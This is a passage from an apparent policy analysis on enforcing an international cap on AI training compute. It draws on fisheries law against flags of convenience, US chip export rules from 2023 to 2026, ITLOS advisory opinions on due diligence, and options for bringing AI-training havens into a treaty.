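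The wording of the import rule is the useful part of the case for anyone drafting a compute cap. A rule that depends on what a finished model contains will miss an offence that left no copy in the model. A cap would have to bar models based on how developers trained them, as the shrimp law barred shrimp based on how crews caught it.

### Models that never reach a customs post

Even a well-drafted rule applies only when a company offers something for sale. A developer could use a prohibited model inside its own business to design drugs, trade shares or write the software for its next model. The AI Act's preamble leaves part of this gap open by excluding a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Trager and colleagues' supply-chain rule would reach further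 and cover a drug designed with uncertified AI, but customs officers could not tell how the drug was designed by inspecting it.

Exclusion from the market also has to cost a developer more than it earns from the prohibited training. At 2025 rental prices, a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $170 million. A developer shut out of the coalition's markets could recover that sum from a few large customers elsewhere, though it would also have to pay for staff, experiments and the computing needed to serve users. A government that wanted the model for its own use might not care about sales.

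Published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder still to exclude. Once a developer posts them online, anyone can download them and offer the model from a server inside the coalition. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Its R1 model remained free to download, and American companies including Microsoft were offering copies from their own servers. Because the order concerned personal data, these copies did not defeat its purpose, but they would have defeated a ban on the model. A coalition could ban companies on its territory from hosting a listed model, which would stop large commercial services but not a private user with enough chips.

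A developer can also transfer a model's abilities through distillation, which uses one model's answers as training data for another. A company could train a prohibited model in a haven, then distil it into a smaller one inside the coalition in a training run that complied with the cap. EU seafood rules have a similar loophole, since farmed salmon needs no catch certificate even if the farm fed it illegally caught fish.

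Finally, the buyer may not know which model a service uses. A French company might buy a translation tool from a Dutch supplier that sends each request to a model in another country. Customs officers can use a DNA test to check whether a fillet is toothfish. By contrast, inspectors who obtained a model's weights could count its parameters, but they could not work out from the count how long the developer had trained it. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^24, but the finished file would be the same size.

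The seller would therefore have to prove where and how the training took place, as a toothfish importer has to produce a catch document. Trager and colleagues expect regulators in a certified country to be able to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer declared. A haven might offer no such check, and a coalition could refuse its models for that reason alone. A dishonest seller would then have a strong incentive to claim that a model from the haven came from a certified data centre. To catch the lie, inspectors would have to compare the claimed training run with that data centre's records of what its chips had done.

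## Regulating the owner instead of the vessel or the data centre

A Spanish shipowner who registers a trawler in Equatorial Guinea changes the law that governs the trawler, but the owner is still Spanish. Spain can punish its citizens for profiting from illegal fishing under any flag. The owner's home state has often joined the relevant fisheries treaty even when the flag state has not.

### What a state may demand of its nationals

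Lawyers call this power jurisdiction by nationality, or active personality. *Engaging Asian States on Combating IUU Fishing* (Honniball, 2021) describes it as one of the oldest grounds for applying a state's law, older than the modern idea that law mainly follows territory. It exists alongside the flag state's authority, so an owner may have to obey both states' laws. Governments also use it for other offences. Since 1977, for example, the United States has made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials abroad.

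Making a law for people abroad is easier than enforcing it. Spanish police can't arrest a Spaniard in Equatorial Guinea without that country's consent, so Spain has to wait until the offender comes home or go after property in Spain. Nationality rules therefore work best against owners who keep their houses, bank accounts or offices in the state that wants to punish them.

International law generally treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Barcelona Traction* in 1970, when it refused to let Belgium bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. If a Spaniard owns a trawler through a Panamanian company, Spain has authority over the Spaniard but, under this rule, not over the company. A law aimed at owners therefore has to cover the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the vessel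 and collects the profit.

States clearly have a right to regulate their nationals' fishing, but how far they must do so is less settled. Article 117 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take the measures for their nationals needed to conserve fish on the high seas, but it doesn't list those measures. The regional bodies for Indian Ocean tuna and the Antarctic have adopted more detailed rules, which bind only their members. Honniball suggests a separate treaty on nationals, and sees a parallel with port controls, which developed into global standards in a similar way.

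### Fines in the European Union and Spain

The EU's regulation on illegal fishing, the source of the yellow and red cards, also has a chapter on the EU's own nationals. Article 39 forbids them to support or engage in IUU fishing, including by working on, operating or beneficially owning a blacklisted vessel. Member states must help each other identify offenders and must act against them. Article 40 forbids nationals to sell fishing vessels to the operators of blacklisted ones, and bars those operators from public aid.

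In 2018, the European Commission proposed minimum fines of three to five times the value of the fish, rising to five to eight times for repeat offenders. Honniball doubts that this would deter repeat offenders whose other profitable offences go undetected. Suppose an owner's profit is 40 percent of the catch's value, as in the earlier toothfish example. A fine of three times the value makes illegal fishing unprofitable on average only if officials catch and fine more than

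0.4 ÷ 3 = 13 percent

of offences. With a fine of eight times the value, 5 percent would be enough. Nobody knows the real rate, and both results assume that the owner pays.

Spain had particular reason to act, because companies in Galicia, its main fishing region, were behind many of the vessels that poached toothfish. It amended its fisheries law in 2014 so that officials could fine Spaniards who own, manage, insure or work on IUU vessels under foreign flags. In 2016, the government imposed fines totalling almost €18 million on people and companies connected with Vidal Armadores, a Galician family business. The fines concerned four toothfish vessels, including the *Kunlun*, which later became the *Asian Warrior*.

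A criminal case against members of the same business failed on 23 December 2016, when Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the country's criminal courts had no jurisdiction. The obstacle, Honniball explains, was double criminality, a rule that let Spain try its nationals for conduct abroad only if the conduct was also a crime where it took place. That condition is very hard to meet on the high seas, under the flag of a state that has no such crime.

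A law that capped the compute AI companies could use abroad would run into the same double criminality rule. A haven is attractive because it has not made large training runs illegal, so a prosecutor could never show a run was a crime there. Legislators would have to exempt the offence from the rule in advance, or rely on fines, which worked better for Spain.

### EU pressure on Asian governments

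If the EU alone punished its nationals, shipowners elsewhere would gain an advantage over European ones. The EU has therefore used its card system to press other governments to pass similar laws. Honniball examined the EU's formal dealings with Cambodia, Sri Lanka, South Korea, the Philippines, Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam between 2012 and 2017. He found that the Commission asked Asian governments, among other things, to control their nationals, even though the card system officially judges countries only as flag, port, coastal and market states.

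Taiwan tightened its law after such a request. Its vessel owners had been prominent users of flags of convenience, and the Commission gave it a yellow card in 2015. The next year, Taiwan raised the penalties for citizens who invest in foreign-flagged fishing vessels without permission, and the Commission withdrew the card in 2019. Honniball concludes that both the EU and the Asian states improved their laws on nationals, but he worries about legal certainty because the EU was threatening countries with trade bans partly over a duty that international law does not yet define clearly.

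### Insurers and subsidies

Owners also depend on insurers, which are easier to find than the owners themselves. An insurer has a licence, an office and a regulator, and an owner who cannot get insurance may struggle to borrow against a vessel or enter some ports. In 2017, CCAMLR, the Antarctic fisheries commission, adopted an EU proposal to extend its rules on members' nationals to insurance providers. Members can now be expected to stop their insurers from covering blacklisted vessels. But an owner may do without insurance on an old ship that is worth little, or buy it from an insurer in a country outside the commission. Owners of sanctioned tankers similarly turned to Russian insurers when Western ones withdrew.

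Governments are important funders of fishing, through cheap fuel, tax breaks and help with building vessels. The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect on 15 September 2025, forbids members to subsidise a vessel or operator after a finding of IUU fishing. The flag state, a coastal state (for fishing in its waters) or a regional fisheries body can make the finding. Because the ban covers operators as well as vessels, a company cannot keep its subsidy just by reflagging the ship.

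The agreement also bans subsidies for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages, and calls for special care before members subsidise vessels that fly another state's flag. But it does not require anyone to investigate, and it binds only the WTO members that have accepted it. It will lapse four years after it took effect unless members agree on broader subsidy rules or decide to keep it.

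An AI coalition could similarly deny tax breaks and cheap land to companies that trained prohibited models abroad, and forbid its banks to finance data centres in havens. Chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $3.1 billion, so most builders would need outside money, but a developer that rented the same computation for $170 million might not need any.

### Proving who the owner is

All these penalties depend on identifying the owner, and this is where they most often fail. A Panamanian company may own a single trawler, while a company in Belize holds its shares and a local lawyer is the director of both. The registry lists only the first company. An investigator has to request records from two governments, and may find only the lawyer's name in them, not the name of the person who receives the money. EU law only requires member states to encourage their nationals to report interests in foreign-flagged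 fishing vessels, so owners who want to stay hidden can choose not to report theirs.

Large AI developers are much easier to identify than the owners of fishing vessels, and a developer would have trouble denying that a new model was its own once it started selling it. This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. An unknown start-up can carry out a training run that needs 1,000 chips for a month, and a large company can pay it for the result.

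### American chip rules that follow the parent company

The United States already uses the customer's corporate nationality to decide which sales of advanced AI chips need a licence. These unilateral export controls are directed mainly at China and do not enforce any treaty. Unlike Spain's fishing law, they target foreign companies. The United States claims authority over the chips because they depend on American technology.

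The first such rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, required sellers to obtain a licence before exporting advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself was. Selling to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore required a licence, just as selling to its parent did. The test does not depend on the place of incorporation, which a shipowner can easily change.

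In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new system of worldwide licences. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the new system, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

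The 2023 requirement covered buying chips but not renting them. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that its export controls did not cover remote computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore lawfully rent chips in South-East Asia that they could not buy.

A separate rule deals with companies that Washington has blacklisted. Before September 2025, restrictions on a listed company did not automatically cover its legally distinct subsidiaries. That month, BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, as Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains. The rule therefore covers a company in which two listed companies hold 30 and 25 percent, but not one in which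 a listed company holds 49 percent and a friendly, unlisted investor holds the rest.

BIS suspended this Affiliates Rule in November 2025, after little more than a month. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. On the same day, China announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two more months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes that decision to trade talks between the two countries. The timing suggests that the Affiliates Rule has become a bargaining chip. A coalition that relied on one member's export controls would have to expect such suspensions.

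### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026, a new rule extended the parent-company test to rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies worldwide.

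The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At the usual 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete a 10^24 FLOP run and more than ten years for one of 10^26. The rule would hold back a company trying to compete with the leading American models, but a Chinese developer could stay below the threshold and still carry out a training run that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway amount to about seven times the threshold.

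Three other provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot divide one large cluster between two buildings on paper.
- **Changes of use.** An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it transfers them to serve Chinese ones above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.
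- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already supplied such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is, because they might be diverted to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if only one has an American parent.

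ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the restricted countries must still identify the end users. It also describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting other chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, yet officials were still arguing in November 2026 about why the department had not restricted chip exports to Megaspeed sooner. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China.

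Chinese developers expect the rule to slow them down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, thinks losing its overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. It also reports, from one source, that another developer, Z.AI, might have to postpone its next flagship model into 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's assumes it would lose all access, whereas the rule allows licences and small rentals. Better defences against distillation at American companies are also slowing Chinese developers. Even so, a rule based on ownership seems able to delay a well-funded company considerably when one country controls the chips.

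### Binding American engineers and investors

Some American rules bind American nationals, as Spain's fishing law binds Spanish ones. In October 2022, BIS barred "US persons", a term that includes citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. Some American engineers in China stopped work or left their jobs within days. They had more to lose than a toothfish poacher because most expected to return home and their employers could easily see who held an American passport.

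The US Treasury applied the same principle to funders. Under a rule that took effect in January 2025, American investors could not fund Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and had to report investments in developers of models above 10^23. They also had to take reasonable steps to keep foreign companies under their control from making the forbidden investments. The rule shows that a government can use a compute threshold to regulate what its nationals do abroad. To enforce a cap, the government would have to apply the threshold to training as well as investment, and to every country instead of only China.

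### Who operates data centres outside the United States

A government can also regulate the companies that run data centres abroad. If an American cloud provider operates a site in Brazil, the US government could order the provider to report or stop a large training run there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many data centres such orders could reach.

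The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a combined reported investment of $360 billion. These included existing and planned data centres, supercomputers and cloud services. The researchers recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it, and used investment as a rough substitute for computing power, which few projects disclosed.

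| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, outside China | 6% | 1% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Under 1% |
| From the host country, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

Foreign companies therefore operated about 280 of the 775 projects, or about 36 percent, and these accounted for about 49 percent of the investment. Richardson and colleagues give 53 percent of investment in their discussion, apparently because they include Chinese companies' data centres in China. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, American companies operated 27 percent, which accounted for 56 percent of the investment.

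To estimate Washington's total reach, the researchers started from another group's finding that 54 percent of the world's large-scale computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the remainder, the total is

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76,

or about three-quarters of world capacity. The figure is rough. More than half the projects have no known operator, public information on China is thin, and a planned project may never open. Data collection also ended in 2024, before much of the recent building in South-East Asia.

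The estimate measures where the United States might claim authority, not where it has control. The host state has authority over the building and could forbid the operator to obey a foreign order. The EU has had such a law against certain American sanctions since 1996. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate with host governments. A company that wanted to escape a cap could also choose a local operator, so American companies' current market share overstates Washington's power to stop it.

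### Keeping American data centres at home

In November 2026, President Trump raised the possibility of a much simpler restriction, a ban on American companies building AI data centres abroad, according to Hale (2026) in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. Four days earlier, the new chip rule had given American-owned data centres in five countries easier access to chips than their local competitors had.

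A ban would use jurisdiction by nationality directly, and would make it harder for an American developer to move its training abroad. If it covered only construction, the developer could still rent chips from a foreign operator. A ban would also weaken the power that Richardson and colleagues describe, which the US government exercises through American cloud companies. If those companies stopped expanding abroad, local or Chinese operators would run more of the world's new data centres, and the government would have fewer companies there to give orders to. Richardson and colleagues instead recommend encouraging American operators to stay in important locations.

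For a compute cap, whether the coalition should keep its own companies out of havens depends on chip supply. If it can keep advanced chips out of havens, it loses little by keeping its companies out as well. If havens can buy chips elsewhere, the coalition would do better to have a member's company running the data centre.

### If the parent company itself moves

A company can also change its nationality. The medical device maker Medtronic became Irish in 2015 by merging with a smaller company based in Ireland, but its management stayed in Minnesota. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025. After a genuine move like Manus's, a rule based on where a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is located may no longer apply.

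Tax law offers one answer. Since 2004, the United States has generally continued to tax a company as American after such a merger if its former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. Groups with substantial business in the new country are exempt. A government could similarly keep applying a compute cap to a developer that had moved abroad while the same shareholders controlled it. The new home state might well object, and enforcement would still depend on people or property within the old state's reach.

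A state could forbid its nationals to work on a prohibited training run anywhere, as the EU forbids its nationals to crew blacklisted fishing vessels. This would still cover many of an AI company's people if the company incorporated elsewhere, because they would remain citizens of that state. But large AI companies recruit from all over the world. An Indian engineer who left San Francisco for a haven would no longer be subject to American rules based on nationality or residence.

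The old home state may also be able to control what the company takes with it. When Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, the Chinese government opened a review of the deal, even though the start-up had already moved to Singapore. The United States briefly had a rule that could have served this purpose, the AI Diffusion Rule, which created export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The November 2026 rule abolished that category of controls, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a departing developer would not need a licence under it to take its models along.

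American chip controls would still apply after the company moved. The November rule covers American chips after resale and inside foreign-made machines, and BIS could rewrite its list of restricted customers to include a company that had left to avoid a cap. These controls would work as long as the company needed American chips. If its parent, staff and hardware all came from outside the coalition, only the host state would still have clear authority to stop the training run.

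## What the host state owes and what would bring it into a treaty

Whether a host state has any duty to stop a training run depends mainly on which treaties it has joined. The closest legal guidance comes from two advisory opinions of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the court that decided the *Saiga* case. An advisory opinion answers a legal question without settling a dispute, and it isn't binding, but governments and other courts give it considerable weight.

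### Due diligence at sea

In March 2013, a fisheries commission of seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a flag state owes when its vessels fish illegally in another country's waters. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015), the judges answered in April 2015, agreeing unanimously that the flag state must take the measures necessary to keep its vessels from fishing illegally there. They also held, by 18 votes to 2, that the flag state is liable only for failing in its own duty, not for the vessel's offence itself.

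That duty is one of due diligence, so a state must do its utmost to prevent the offence but does not guarantee that every captain will obey. According to the full opinion, ITLOS (2015), a flag state must mark its vessels properly, monitor them and set penalties high enough to deter offenders and take away their profits. If a coastal state reports a vessel, the flag state must investigate, act if appropriate and tell the coastal state what it did. The number of offences is irrelevant, so a state can breach its duty over a single vessel.

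By this standard, a state can do its duty without stopping the offender. Honduras, for example, did fairly well with the *Wisdom Sea Reefer*, even though the ship escaped to another flag.

The flag states had not joined the West African fisheries convention, but the judges could still find duties for them in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which nearly all of them had joined. The judges' answer covered only the waters of the fisheries convention's seven member states, not the high seas.

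### Sponsoring states "of convenience"

The tribunal took the idea of due diligence from an opinion its Seabed Disputes Chamber had given four years earlier. Under the UN Convention, the International Seabed Authority manages mining on the seabed beyond national waters. A private company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, had agreed to sponsor a foreign-owned company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). Nauru wanted to know how much it might have to pay if NORI caused damage, and in 2010 the Authority's council put the question to the chamber.

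*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011) holds that a sponsoring state owes due diligence, and that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. A state that ignores plausible signs of danger fails in this duty even if the evidence is incomplete.

The judges refused to set a lower general standard for poor states. They reasoned that a lower standard would lead companies from rich countries to set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". Their term for states that might host such subsidiaries was sponsoring states "of convenience". They accepted that the duty to take precautions could be stricter for states with more scientific and technical capability, and added that developing states should receive the help they need,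 including training.

On Nauru's question about liability, the chamber held that a sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused damage. Under general international law, a state can be responsible for a breach even if the breach caused no material damage. The drafters of a compute cap would do better to follow the general rule, because a forbidden training run may harm nobody for months, and it would then be very hard to prove that a host state's poor inspections caused the harm.

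### The Metals Company applies in Washington

The chamber expected companies to look for small, poor sponsors. But in 2025 NORI's current owner, a Canadian firm called The Metals Company, turned to the United States, which never joined the UN Convention. A 1980 American law allows the government to license seabed mining in international waters. Observers saw the move as an attempt to get around the Authority, which had failed for years to finish its mining rules, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*.

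Unlike a ship, which may not sail under two flags, The Metals Company has so far kept its contract under the treaty while seeking a permit outside it. Its American arm applied in Washington, while NORI held on to its exploration contract with the Authority. The Authority asked its technical committee to look for possible breaches of contract. In June 2026, NORI sued to stop the Authority from cancelling the contract, which was due for renewal in July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that this case and one by a sister company, TOML, are the first contentious proceedings in the chamber's history. At its July meeting, the Authority's council extended the disputed contract and delayed the mining rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

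The Metals Company does not appear to have that permit yet. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency responsible, has certified the company's application for an exploration licence. Two conservation groups sued over this on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both the licence and a permit for commercial mining (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). More than 40 governments support a moratorium on mining in international waters (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining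 Moratorium*, 2026), but they have no vote in the US decision.

Article 139(1) of the UN Convention, reproduced in *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), makes member states responsible for seabed activities by companies that have their nationality or that their nationals effectively control. Canada is a member, so other members could argue that Canada has to restrain The Metals Company even though the United States would issue the permit.

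The United States may also have duties. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that a state that licenses seabed mining without joining the UN Convention must still prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects in advance. Mathlouthi bases these duties on customary law and finds evidence for them in US practice and in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did join. The UN Convention's rule on pollution from seabed mining does not bind the United States, but Mathlouthi would use it as evidence of what due diligence requires. On this view, staying outside the UN Convention concentrates responsibility on the state that issues the licence.

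The seabed case differs from the usual flag of convenience because the haven is the United States, the world's richest country. Help with inspections or a share of the profits would hardly have changed its position. An AI agreement that the United States refused to join would have the same problem on a larger scale, since most of the world's AI computing is there.

### Three positions for a host of AI training

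If the host is a party to the treaty, the cap binds it directly. Scher and colleagues' draft also requires parties to prevent forbidden training. When a private company does the training, a court would probably read this as a duty of due diligence, so the host would need a law, a way to find large clusters, inspectors and serious penalties. If it had all of these and still missed a well-hidden run, it would not necessarily be in breach. A poor host could not use its budget as an excuse for weak inspections. If the government trained the model itself, due diligence would not matter, because a state is directly responsible for what its own agencies do.

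*The host is a non-party.* The cap does not bind it, and it has more freedom than the flag states had in the West African case. Those states were outside a regional treaty but were parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which supplied general duties and a system of courts. AI has no comparable general treaty, so other governments would have to rely on the few relevant duties in general international law.

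| Duty under general law | Main authority | Difficulty for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Not to knowingly let one's territory be used against other states' rights | *Corfu Channel*, International Court of Justice, 1949 | Training a model may violate no other state's rights |
| To prevent significant harm across borders | *Pulp Mills*, the same court, 2010, and the International Law Commission's articles of 2001 | The articles cover harm through an activity's physical consequences |
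| To assess serious cross-border risks in advance | *Pulp Mills* and the 2011 seabed opinion | General law does not specify what the assessment must contain |
| To take precautions when evidence is incomplete | The 2011 seabed opinion | The judges saw only a trend towards a customary rule |

*Pulp Mills* concerned a paper mill on a river between Uruguay and Argentina, where anyone could measure the pollution. Sediment from a seabed mine also drifts beyond the licensed area, which is central to Mathlouthi's argument. But a training run sends nothing harmful across a border while it is under way. The danger is what someone may later do with the model, or what the model may do, and governments disagree about how large it is.

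Customary law sets no limit of 10^24 FLOP and gives governments no right to send inspectors, even if they accept the danger. A government could sue the host in the International Court of Justice only if the host had accepted the court's jurisdiction. A treaty can provide all three, so the general duties are a poor substitute for membership. These duties could become stronger if most countries adopted a cap, because other governments could then argue, as Mathlouthi does about pollution, that the treaty shows what a careful state would do. The haven could reply that it had objected to the cap from the start.

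A host state could easily not know what its data centres are running, for example when a foreign operator rents chips to a subsidiary of a company from a third country. In *Corfu Channel*, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that Albania's control over its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines, but inferred that knowledge from the circumstances, including the watch Albania kept on its coast. A government could genuinely be unaware of a thousand chips in an ordinary commercial building, but it would have trouble claiming that it had noticed nothing after approving a new 140-megawatt connection for a single site.

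A host state also has a weaker claim to ignorance once it has been warned. An AI treaty could give host states the same duty to investigate reports that flag states have. The duty would need a short deadline, because a government that took two months to answer could leave enough time for two 29-day training runs. If the host state had not joined the treaty, a formal warning would at least create a record that it knew of the risk.

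### Sending the haven a bill

Proving a breach would matter more if the haven had to pay for it. Australia's pursuit of the *Viarsa 1* cost about $10 million, according to Noone's *Flags of Convenience*. Jessica Ford, an expert on illegal fishing at Australia's national science agency, and her colleagues propose that coastal states recover such costs from the flag state instead of searching for an owner behind several shell companies. The 2015 opinion gives coastal states a legal basis for such claims, provided that both states belong to the UN Convention. When Noone wrote in July 2022, no coastal state had brought such a case over illegal fishing.

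A successful claim could change the economics of a small registry. A $10 million bill would equal about 4,000 years of the income Sierra Leone reported from fishing vessels on its open register. Vanya Vulperhorst of the conservation group Oceana points out that owners would move to another flag, and that countries which earn well from cargo ships might accept an occasional fine as a business cost. The bill could also do great harm in a poor country. For Togo, it would be half of what the economy earns from fisheries.

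International tribunals have compensated states only for "extraordinary costs", a legal obstacle that Wold (2023) identifies in *Countermeasures and Cost Recovery Against Flag States*. He argues that observers, vessel tracking and cameras qualify because governments pay for them to deal with an extraordinary problem. A flag state would answer that fisheries agencies buy these things every year. The cost of a single long chase is easier to present as extraordinary than a permanent monitoring budget.

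Wold thinks countermeasures may work better, such as banning a country's main exports even though a trade agreement forbids it, or boarding its vessels on the high seas. Countermeasures require a prior violation, so governments could use them against a treaty party that ignored the compute cap. Against a non-party, they would first have to prove a breach of the vague general duties in the table.

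Liability would also be a weaker deterrent for AI hosts than for states that flag fishing vessels. Suppose a host collects a tenth of what a developer pays to rent its chips. It would earn $17 million from a 10^26 FLOP run costing $170 million, so it would still come out ahead if it were certain to face a $10 million liability. It would earn only $170,000 from a 10^24 FLOP run, which a 2 percent chance of the same liability would outweigh. Lawsuits could therefore deter hosts of small runs, if a court had jurisdiction, but only claims for the harm itself would be large enough to deter hosts of the largest runs. Those claims would be the hardest to prove, and no haven could pay them if the harm were catastrophic.

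### Paying a haven to close

Wold also suggests that states could pay badly run registries to close. This would be cheap because registries earn so little from fishing vessels. Wold expects the displaced vessels to eventually register with a flag state that controls them rather than become stateless.

Paying states to close lax registries works only if nearly all such registries close. Otherwise the vessels move to the remaining ones, which can then charge more. Payments can also encourage a government to open a registry in order to be paid to close it. Donors could reduce that risk by making the same annual payment to every state that joined a treaty and kept its rules, including states that had never run an open registry.

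A state that hosts AI training could join a treaty and still keep its data centres open, selling their capacity for permitted work such as running existing models. A fair payment would therefore cover only the difference between what developers would pay for forbidden training runs and what other customers would pay to use the same chips. If demand for computing stays strong, that difference may be small. It would be larger for a country that had attracted investors because it was outside the cap.

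The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is encouraging evidence that payments can bring states into a treaty. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of replacing these chemicals in developing countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade with non-parties, which gave states another reason to join. Substitutes for the chemicals already existed or were being developed, whereas a government that wants a more powerful model than the cap allows has no substitute.

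### Inspectors and access to AI

Some hosts would be willing to enforce a cap but have nobody who can inspect a data centre. Trager and colleagues expect that monitoring by the international organisation would let such states join the certification scheme at low cost, because they would share one pool of experts instead of each training its own. This would apply the Hamburg chamber's combination of equal standards and extra help. But the inspectors would see valuable secrets, and Trager and colleagues warn that some states might try to use the organisation to obtain leading companies' technology.

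Inspectors are no help if a government has decided to shelter a developer. To join a treaty, such a government would have to gain something it could not get outside. In fishing, this has often been a catch quota. Trager and colleagues want their proposed organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. That seems plausible for countries that depend on both for trade and chips, but less certain for a government that regards powerful AI as essential to its defence.

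The seabed treaty shows how rules for sharing benefits can go wrong. It reserves half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and for developing states. NORI obtained its area this way, with Nauru as sponsor, so a privilege for poor countries became useful to a foreign company. The treaty's rules on sharing technology and revenue were also among the reasons the United States refused to sign in 1982. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994, but the Senate has never approved the treaty.

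An AI coalition could run into both problems. If it gave each poor member a fixed allowance of computing power, a foreign developer might offer to rent it. Services that the member's hospitals, schools and firms use directly would be harder to resell. The richest members would also have to believe that keeping havens closed was worth what they gave away.

### When a small outsider can end the treaty

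In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a cap, while other states with much less capacity to develop advanced AI do not. He thinks it more likely that every possible host would join, because the risk threatens everyone and the signatories would put pressure on the others. He uses the more pessimistic case to test whether the agreement would survive it.

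A group made up of NATO and China would be powerful, but it would leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are essential to the chip supply, and likely hosts such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies. The group could stop chips from reaching a haven only with help from some of these countries, or through American controls on foreign products that use American technology.

Finke treats a non-signatory catching up as a likely reason for the agreement to end. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. He thinks a realistic chance of a non-signatory overtaking the signatories could qualify. But states whose negotiators had read his paper would struggle to invoke Article 62, because they would have foreseen the change, so an explicit withdrawal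 clause would be safer.

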